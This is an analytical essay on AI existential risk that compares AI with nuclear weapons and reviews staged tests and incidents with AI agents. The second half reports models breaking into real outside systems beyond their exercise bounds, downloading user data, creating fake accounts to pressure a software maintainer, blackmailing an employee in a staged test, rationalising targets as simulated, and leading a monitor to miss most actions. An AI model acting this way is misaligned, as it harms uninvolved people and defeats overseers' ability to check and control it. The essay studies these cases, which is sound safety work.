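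### The size of the danger

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". Hundreds of people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The sentence ranks AI among the world's priorities, but it gives no probability of extinction and does not imply that AI works like a bomb. It also lists extinction from AI alongside nuclear war, which might not cause extinction. Climate scientists have estimated that famine after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, which would leave survivors.

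In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humanity on the eve of an intelligence explosion to small children playing with a bomb. A sensible child would put the bomb down and fetch an adult, but in Bostrom's picture there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and no adult to fetch. The comparison is therefore about coordination as well as the size of the danger, because one careless developer would be enough to cause a disaster. It also assumes that the danger would arrive suddenly, which is the part of the intelligence explosion idea with the least evidence.

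*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, objects to this suddenness and proposes nuclear winter as a better model than nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks the sun, harvests fail, and the damage spreads through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. This model fits the way people might gradually lose control by handing decisions to machines. It fits a scheming machine less well because such a machine, unlike smoke, could change its plans when people respond.

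### Whether a bomb could set the air on fire

In the summer of 1942 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists in Berkeley, California, to work out whether an atomic bomb was possible. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy they released might then make neighbouring nuclei fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

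Hans Bethe, another of the theorists, thought this implausible from the start, but Oppenheimer took it seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell Arthur Compton, who led the research in Chicago. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the later remark that this would be "the ultimate catastrophe" and that even slavery under the Nazis would be better than taking the chance. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe later insisted that probability was irrelevant because ignition was impossible.

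Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a 1946 report known as LA-602. A fire can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. The gain would come mainly from this reaction:

<sup>14</sup>N + <sup>14</sup>N → <sup>24</sup>Mg + α + 17.7 MeV

Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse to form a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), releasing about two million times as much energy as burning a molecule of natural gas. The heated air would lose energy through its electrons, which give off radiation as they fly past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy would escape.

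Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another at such energies, so the physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They treated each nucleus as a target of 2 barns (a barn is a unit of area used in nuclear physics), though measurements of neutrons hitting nitrogen had shown peaks of only about an eighth of a barn. They also assumed that every hit would release the full 17.7 MeV.

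They then divided the losses by the gains to get a safety factor. If the factor were below 1, the air would burn. Even with the exaggerated assumptions, the lowest factor was about 1.6, at around 100 billion degrees. A bomb would have to split more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, without wasting any energy, to heat enough air to that temperature, whereas the Hiroshima bomb split less than one kilogram.

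Physicists could answer the question because they knew the law of conservation of energy, could list the relevant reactions, and could put an upper limit on each. Even so, the report called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and the experimental evidence was thin.

This caution was reasonable. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. Their physics was good, but they had left out a reaction because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would take almost no part in the explosion. They had also used a best guess instead of an upper limit. Fallout from the test poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died.

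The chance of a mistake in a calculation also limits how confident anyone can be that a project is safe. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that a proof of safety contains a serious error, and one chance in 100 of disaster if it does. The total risk is then at least 1/1,000 × 1/100, or ten in a million, which is more than three times Compton's limit.

### Whether anyone could do the same for AI

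Idle Words opens with the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, then turns to the fear that AI will improve itself in a runaway reaction. The two fears have a similar form. Air burns if each heated region gains more energy than it loses, and an intelligence explosion happens if each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

But no known law fixes how much harder each improvement in AI is to find than the last, so researchers have to estimate it from past progress. A calculation of existential risk would also have to cover what goals training produces and how well people could defend themselves. Exaggerating every danger, as the physicists did, would not help, because assuming the worst at each step makes catastrophe almost certain, while assuming the best makes it almost impossible.

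The physicist Max Tegmark has nevertheless urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligence. He and three co-authors tried to estimate part of it in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which treats oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. When the system was 400 points ahead on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in a debating game and about 9% of the time in a war game. Such estimates are useful for comparing methods of oversight. But they are not comparable to a safety factor, because they vary more than fivefold with the choice of game, and nobody knows which game a real struggle for control would resemble.

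Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is over 30,000 times Compton's limit. But Hubinger's number is a personal judgement, so the two are different kinds of number, and a sceptic could add that nobody can prove the risk from any truly new technology is below three in a million. Teller's worry deserved years of attention, unlike the disasters anyone can invent for any project, because it was about a definite reaction and a calculation could have confirmed it. The arguments about AI are less definite than Teller's worry, but more definite than an invented disaster, because researchers can test some of the steps on existing systems.

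### Bomb and model side by side

The table compares an atomic bomb with an advanced AI system.

| | Atomic bomb | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Destroying a target, or threatening to | Almost any task that uses information |
| Scarce materials | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, most of all for training |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own fissile material | Anyone who has the file can copy it, but needs chips to run it |
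| Visibility of tests | Shock waves and radioactive traces reveal most explosions | A test looks much like other work in a data centre |
| Civilian value | Almost none for the bomb itself, some for nuclear power | Very large, across most of the economy |
| Ability to act by itself | None beyond following its mechanism | Agents choose their own steps, sometimes including ones nobody wanted |
| Understanding of the mechanism | Physicists can predict most of what it does from known laws | Developers mostly have to find out what a model does by testing it |

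Some differences make AI less dangerous. A bomb does its damage in an instant, whereas an AI system that set out to harm people would have to complete many steps, such as obtaining money or breaking into a network, and people could interrupt any of them. Developers can study weaker models before they build stronger ones. Many of AI's valuable civilian uses also help people protect themselves, such as finding flaws in software before criminals do.

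Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, add that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even an old bomb changes a country's position in the world. They argue that the value of AI, by contrast, rises gradually with its performance. If they are right, rivals and regulators should have more time to react to AI than they had to react to the atomic bomb in 1945. Horowitz and Kahn concede, however, that a superintelligence might bring a sudden and lasting advantage.

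Other differences make AI more dangerous. Unlike a bomb, an AI could choose its target, persuade its guards or design a better AI. It could also switch to another plan when somebody gets in the way, which neither a bomb nor the heat-seeking missile can do. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's computers chose a target, though only to cheat on a test. AI also now does a growing share of the research on its own successors. All of this requires only instrumental intelligence. Because an AI may have no cities to lose, it would also be harder to deter than a nuclear power.

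Gibbons draws a useful parallel between who makes the decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a leading AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually contribute to harming millions. But a launch can kill within half an hour, while any harm from a release comes later, when people misuse the model. The parallel is a good argument for involving more people in both decisions, but it is less relevant to machines with aims of their own, because Gibbons is describing misuse.

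### A race in which everyone can lose

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop advanced AI before China did. Three months later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons reports.

The original Manhattan Project is an awkward model. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning this, but nearly everyone else stayed. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, uses the history of the bomb to examine why people at AI companies keep building something they think could destroy civilisation. Some of their arguments sound much like the bomb scientists', and Tallarita concludes that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will very probably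 build it.

Rivals might race even when they would all prefer to stop. Suppose a country values winning at 100, losing at 0 and ruin at −1,000. If only its rival races, there is a 10% chance of ruin, so staying out is worth −100. If the country also races, the risk of ruin stays at 10% and it has an even chance of winning if ruin is avoided, so racing is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −55. It should therefore race, although both countries would do better if neither raced, since there would then be no risk of ruin.

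If competition makes both sides careless, and joining therefore raises the risk of ruin to 15%, racing is worth 42.5 − 150 = −107.5. The country should then stay out even if its rival carries on. Much of the dispute about racing depends on how much joining adds to the total risk. People who say "if we don't build it, they will" usually assume that it adds little.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works and finds that scholars mostly avoid calling the whole contest an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. One model in the review, which combines features of arms races and patent races, suggests that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and that spending on safety can increase the risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in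 artificial intelligence* defends the comparison as a warning that unrestrained competition will spread unsafe systems faster. This use of the comparison requires only that rivals fear falling behind, so it still holds despite most of the differences in the table.

### Inspectors and scarce materials

Sam Altman of OpenAI and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, have both proposed something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI. The agency was founded in 1957. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) explains that it promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and inspects civil facilities to check that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert material to make them.

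Inspectors can do this because a bomb needs material that they can weigh. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of the uranium isotope that bombs need, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as a rough guide to how much might be enough for one. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a power station can run safely without making bomb-grade material, so inspectors can also draw a fairly clear line between civilian and military work. AI has no such line, because a system that helps chemists find new medicines could also help a terrorist find nerve agents.

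Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI, which gives the two governments some control over who can train the most capable models. They think preventing misuse after training is nearly impossible, because people can copy a released model and cheaply remove its safeguards.

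Horowitz and Kahn are more pessimistic about chips. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. Smugglers have already taken restricted chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms need fewer chips for the same result. These are good reasons to expect controls on chips to leak and weaken with time, but a delay of a few years could still be valuable if people used it to make AI safer.

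The nuclear record is also better than experts once feared. According to Asterisk's *the puzzle of non proliferation*, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara warned in the 1960s that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Four of them, Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden, never built any, partly because of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and American promises of protection. McNamara worried that the cost of a bomb might fall by a factor of two to five, but Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls by more than that in a single year. A similar treaty for AI would therefore have to work much faster.

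The United States had earlier proposed going much further with the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international authority control of fissionable materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Hatz draws on such failures to answer critics who say that AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare. People can learn what to avoid from an analogy even if it isn't a model to copy. Here the lesson is that a country that is behind will probably refuse a treaty that would keep it behind.

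Hatz also describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which adapts the idea that nuclear powers deter each other because each could destroy the other. Under this proposal, a country that tried to dominate the world with superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage its data centres. Rivals would find it hard to know when to act. They could detect a nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but they might miss the training run that mattered or attack one that did not.

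Klyman and Piliero prefer rules about behaviour to attempts to restrict access to the technology. An American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea requires warnings of dangerous manoeuvres, and they suggest similar warnings about large training runs. They also note that the Americans shared a method of locking nuclear weapons with codes with the Soviets, because each side was safer if the other's weapons were secure. Sharing a similar safeguard for AI would be attractive, but nobody has a reliable one yet.

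The memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki also helped build support for nuclear controls. Garton Ash (2026) asks in his title, *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, whether AI will cause a similar disaster. Such a disaster might lead governments to agree to much stricter rules, but someone who fears extinction cannot count on a smaller disaster coming first.

### Mathematics as a state secret

By the autumn of 2026, AI companies were handling some of their results much as governments handle weapons research. As recently as July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described attacks that its researchers found with a Claude model. One weakened a new method for digital signatures, and the other improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

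In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) was much less open. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers do not share the weaknesses.

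The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, wants more control over AI research on code-breaking. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such research at the agency's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The NSA is considering requiring security clearances for the researchers and claiming the right to see important findings first. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

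Secrecy has a mixed record in nuclear history. Leo Szilard tried to persuade fellow physicists to stop publishing on fission before the war, with limited success. When American work later disappeared from the journals, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin in 1942. Soviet spies then obtained secrets from Los Alamos, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

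Mathematics is harder to keep secret than a bomb. A rival who knows that a weakness exists has reason to look for it, and needs no uranium to exploit it. Two companies have already made such discoveries independently, so a third could too. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin 2026) quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the joint statement cites, argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) also defends testing codes as a way to strengthen them.

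But the secret only has to last until people replace the vulnerable codes. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027, although other organisations may take longer. No similar fix could protect a city from atomic bombs. A temporary delay is therefore more useful here than it was for the bomb, so the case for some secrecy is stronger.

Officials also had to warn the public without helping attackers or causing panic. After a week in which cryptocurrencies plunged, one official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, "Bank accounts are not being drained" (*The world is not ending*, 2026).

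The findings show that a general-purpose model can produce knowledge that a government treats like a weapon. Criminals or a hostile state could cause a catastrophe by using that knowledge to attack banks and hospitals before those institutions had changed their codes, but humanity would survive it. The researchers were looking for weaknesses on purpose, so the case is evidence about what AI can do and not about what it would choose to do.

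### Which inferences survive

Nuclear history is no evidence that AI will probably destroy humanity. A bomb's power comes from physics, and calling AI a bomb does not give it that power. Humanity has survived nuclear weapons so far, but this does not show that it will survive AI. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year since 1945, humanity would still have had about a 44% chance of avoiding one for all 81 years. The record rules out a very high annual risk of nuclear war, but it is little evidence about machines that deterrence might not restrain.

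The lesson about racing is better supported, because it depends on how people behave and not on how the technology works. Governments and scientists can continue with a dangerous project after their original reason has gone, and each may be right that stopping alone would achieve little. An agreement has to offer something to whichever side is behind and include a way to check that both sides keep it. Chips make some checking possible, though they will never be as easy to control as plutonium.

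The argument from atmospheric ignition also holds up as a rule about who has to provide the evidence. Compton wanted the people building the bomb to show that the air would not burn, rather than asking Teller to prove that it would, and they could do so before they tested the bomb. AI developers cannot yet offer a comparable calculation, but they can build in smaller steps, let outsiders test each model, and avoid giving it powers that people could not take back.

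## What tests and incidents with AI agents show

AI developers cannot calculate that a system is safe, but they can observe the agents they already have. Some of the disputed premises imply how such agents will behave. If Bostrom is right, an agent may use means that nobody wanted even when its goal is harmless. If Müller and Cannon are right that a machine able to threaten people could also question its goals, it should sometimes hold back because it judges an action to be wrong. Researchers have looked for both behaviours in staged tests and, since the summer of 2026, in real break-ins.

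### Staged temptations

In the best-known staged test, from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers asked a model to play an AI assistant pursuing a goal for a company. The model learned from the company's emails that an employee who might get in its way was having an affair, and it used this to blackmail the employee. Tests like this are the basis for Hinton's remark that the tiger cub can already blackmail people.

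In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, argue that much of this research repeats the mistakes of earlier attempts to teach apes language. In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers taught signs to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and excited her teachers by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers, and found that the trainers were giving Nim cues without realising it. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange.

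Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in studies of "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. Many of the studies rely on anecdotes. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker online and posed as a blind person, but a researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing. Other studies lack a proper control condition. In one, researchers told models to give wrong answers and the models did so, which may show only that models follow instructions.

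The field also has no agreed theory of what separates scheming from confusion about conflicting orders. A model that wavers between finishing its work and shutting down might waver in the same way between recommending two desserts, though only the first sounds sinister. Summerfield and colleagues also object to words such as "pretending", which imply the model has a settled character behind the role.

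The blackmail test is open to several of these objections. The scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, as Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material. The result shows that a model can produce blackmail, but not how often it would do so in an ordinary office. Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster tells us little about how he behaves off stage. But an agent playing a ruthless assistant can still send real threats if it has access to a real email account.

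Not every staged test finds misconduct. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and found no confirmed cases of sabotage of safety research, although two Claude models often refused to take part.

### Four break-ins

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three real break-ins by its models. In September, it added a fourth and assessed what the incidents showed about the models. All four happened during "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a made-up company's computers and find a hidden piece of data. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. As usual in such exercises, the models ran without the safeguards that normally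 block hacking.

Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. One of those systems leaked a password or similar credential, which the model used to enter a security firm's database. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for its fictional target. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account. An unreleased research model broke into an outside system, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

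In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. It later concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the Mythos 5 incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

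To find out what would have stopped the models, the researchers edited the incident records and reran the models from chosen points. When they added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead in about 45% of them. A flat statement that the target was on the public internet stopped that line of attack, but in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

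Explicit instructions worked better than hints. A notice forbidding access cut how often Opus 4.7 engaged with its target from 69% to 23%, while evidence that the target was an established business made almost no difference. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of which systems were in bounds was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

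The incidents support a modest version of instrumental convergence. Mythos 5's only goal was to win an exercise, but it looked for an email account, a telephone number and cryptocurrency because they would help it win. This behavior is similar to that of the imaginary Go machine that robs a bank.

The models were much less relentless than that machine. After the early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, it tried to give up eight times, but the command for giving up did not work. When researchers offered the research model a way to quit without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of losing its target, whereas a machine that cared only about capturing the flag would have kept looking.

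### The maintainer who was real

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) lists similar accidents at three other companies, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Meta's incident involved its Muse Spark 1.1 model in a test run by an outside party, and a Google model gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

Järviniemi and his co-authors were investigating an incident at AISI, where they work. In July, AISI had deliberately given models internet access for a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

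For the replay, the researchers edited a summary of the model's work up to the attack so that it made clear the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They made up to 16 such edits and ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of editing. Another program simulated the internet, so nobody was at risk. The researchers also asked the models separately about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed.

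After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed its task with all 16 edits in place, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still continued in 3 of 25. They counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so some of these replays may not have ended with a finished attack.

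Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that attacking would harm a real person. This mismatch between answers and actions depended partly on the question's wording, and was clear in only three models when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

The models also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds, all of which favoured carrying on. Mythos 5 sometimes argued that a date in 2026 had to be fake. In 17% of its answers, it used a moral rule as evidence that it was not breaking that rule, reasoning that the maintainer could not be a stranger because a responsible exercise would never send it against one.

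The researchers also built 100 simulated exercises to find out whether the incident was a fluke. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main stated reason when it did not.

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
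| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but the reason GPT-5.5 gave is much less reassuring. The score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model correctly wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

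AISI's study and Anthropic's replays meet much of the criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* because they report frequencies, change one thing at a time and compare several models. Their wording is more open to that criticism. Järviniemi and colleagues describe Mythos 5 as engaging in "motivated reasoning", and much of their evidence is text the model wrote about itself. They acknowledge that they cannot check whether such text reflects how the model reached its decisions.

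### Moral judgement and conduct

These results count against the hope that an agent able to reflect on right and wrong would act on its conclusions. Mythos 5 could work out that an attack would harm a real person, but this did not stop it. The research model behaved similarly. Anthropic collected 300 of its answers about whether it would continue if it were certain that its target was real. In 225 of them, the model indicated that it would stop, but in 210 of those it carried on with its task anyway, usually after narrowing its plans or arguing that the target was simulated.

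An internalist can reply, as in the case of the immoral professor of ethics, that these were not sincere moral judgements. Someone who shares Vallor's view of language models can add that the models lack general intelligence, so we can learn nothing from their conduct about a being that has it. Either reply may be correct, but neither offers much protection, because on both accounts a system can break into computers and discuss the ethics of doing so while lacking whatever would restrain it.

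A better defence of moral reflection is that the models may have acted on a mistake rather than against their judgement. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model. In the other runs, the model may never have considered real-world harm, just as a driver who would condemn texting at the wheel may answer a message without thinking. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, but in those runs it never wrote that both the computers and the people were real.

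The excuses might suggest that moral rules had some influence on the model, since an agent with no regard for people would not need to argue that its victim was imaginary. But the habit could also come from training, where the websites and applications are often simulated. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 had justified reckless or dishonest conduct by pointing out that its environment was simulated.

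Concern about harm and permission did seem to restrain other models, as the table shows. Greater intelligence does not explain the difference, because Mythos 5 behaved worse than several less capable models, while the more capable Mythos 5.1 behaved much better. A more likely explanation is training. Anthropic had made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained one on tasks designed to teach it proper limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it more usable, a decision it now considers a mistake.

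This fits the weak orthogonality thesis, because systems of similar ability can differ a good deal in how they treat people. It does not support the strong thesis that a machine's goals are close to random. Developers could have chosen the better of the two versions.

Even a machine that acted on its moral views would not necessarily be safe. If it disapproved of a task, it might do the work badly without saying so, leaving people no chance to answer its objections or get the work done another way.

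### A tool that misfired, or a warning

The programmer Simon Willison called AISI's incident "entirely unsurprising", because the institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet and turned off their safeguards against hacking. His point about the test is fair, but it does not explain why Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of the simulated exercises and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, since the researchers had turned off the same kind of safeguards for both.

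In Lehmann's *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (2026), Kaplan calls the idea that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense". He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but cannot bite, but considers agents different. He thinks public debate should be about near-term dangers, such as those to cybersecurity. He had already concluded that the model that broke into Hugging Face had no goals of its own.

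Anthropic's findings support much of this. In its four incidents, the company found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to avoid oversight. On this reading, the incidents show that a powerful tool is dangerous when engineers set it up badly, and give no sign of rebellion.

But the argument for existential risk does not depend on AI rebelling against people. Russell's cement works runs the river dry without any hostility, and Mythos 5 attacked real systems to finish an exercise. The findings are therefore evidence against machines seeking power for its own sake, but not against machines doing harm while pursuing a goal that people gave them.

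Anthropic calls the incidents "valuable warning shots". It expects that current training methods can probably correct these particular faults, but warns that similar faults in more capable systems could do far more damage. AISI's table gives one reason to take this warning seriously, because if practical obstacles were mainly what stopped some models, a model better at getting round them might not have stopped.

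The excuses could also make such a system harder to supervise. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reads a model's reasoning and actions afterward. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions as suspicious, apparently because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half of the actions when the reasoning was removed.

### What human hackers have done

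The damage so far is small by the standards of human hacking. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's software belonged to security firms that test new software in isolation. The public software library removed the software in less than an hour. Opus 4.7 did more obvious harm because the database it entered contained real people's records, though it listed only 433 users.

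In 2017, by contrast, hackers from Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine around the world. The White House assessed the damage at more than $10 billion. Human attackers have also used methods like those in the British incident, but more patiently. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years winning the trust of the maintainer of XZ, a small program that many computers rely on. Meanwhile, other accounts, probably fake, pressed the maintainer to share control. Jia Tan then hid a back door in the program, which an engineer discovered in 2024 before it had spread widely.

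People are also still responsible for a good deal of the harm that AI does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers people's attempts to use Claude for operations such as hacking, scams, surveillance and influence campaigns.

Ordinary obstacles slowed the agents too. Mythos 5 decided on its plan within its first 70 actions but needed about 1,300 more to publish anything, mostly because it could not get a usable account. A human criminal would have found this easier. But the agent, unlike a criminal, did not fear prison, and a company could run thousands of copies of it. The four runs of Opus 4.7 that attacked the same wrong company show that copies can make the same mistake.

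These comparisons show that the incidents are weak evidence that today's agents could cause a catastrophe, let alone an existential one. The incidents are better evidence of how the models behave, because an attack can fail or do little damage for reasons other than the attacker's restraint.

### From these agents to stronger ones

Good test results are hard to interpret when a model may have detected the test. In AISI's simulated exercises, Mythos 5's output mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs. Newer Claude models' output mentioned one much more often, and those models also attacked much less, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement is real. Bad results may overstate the danger, since a model that correctly identifies a simulation may do things that it would not do to real people. That explanation has limits, because in the summer's incidents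 models' output also described real situations as simulations.

Tests are also too small to rule out rare behaviour. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. If it made an attempt once in every 1,000 runs on average, there would still be about a 74% chance (0.999<sup>300</sup>) of seeing none in 300 runs. At that rate, a company that gave it a million similar jobs could expect about 1,000 attempts.

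Incidents avoid some of these difficulties because they happen in the real world, but they aren't a representative sample. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents after searching about 141,000 records of runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one run in five. The rates differ mostly because the conditions did, such as whether the internet was really within reach, so neither is a general rate of misbehaviour. All of these runs were also hacking exercises, in which the models were told to attack something.

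Even a single model's future behaviour is hard to predict. The research model stopped its attack by itself, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. But if its decisions all depended on the same mistaken belief, it might never stop.

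A much more capable system would also face different choices. No test has offered a model a realistic chance of escaping human control for good, and none of these agents came close to having one. Models that behave well now may therefore behave very differently later, as with Hinton's tiger cub. Bad behaviour now also doesn't prove that later models will behave badly, because developers can change the training, as Anthropic seems to have done between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

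*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how staff using a long-running model inside the company encountered failures that its earlier tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. Developers can learn from failures this way as long as they survive them and can still switch the model off, but the method cannot show in advance how a system would behave once people could no longer switch it off.

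## What experts and forecasters believe, and where they part

Much of the public debate relies on expert opinion where tests cannot settle the matter. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists some well-known estimates of the chance of disaster, from Yampolskiy's 99.99% to LeCun's view that disaster is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Amodei's estimate of 10–25% is for a "catastrophic outcome", which need not be existential. Famous people are not a representative sample, so several groups have surveyed researchers and forecasters more systematically.

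### What AI researchers say

Grace has led four rounds of AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She and her colleagues published the 2024 results in September 2026. Alexander reports that 1,580 researchers took part, most of them academics without ties to AI companies. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to the usual definition of existential risk. Most (72%) wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

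The earlier results were similar. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report on 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, of whom 38% to 51% gave a chance of at least 10%, depending on the wording. The median answer has been 5% or 10% on every version of the question since 2016. Concern may have grown a little by 2024, but that year's figure is only slightly above the top of the earlier range.

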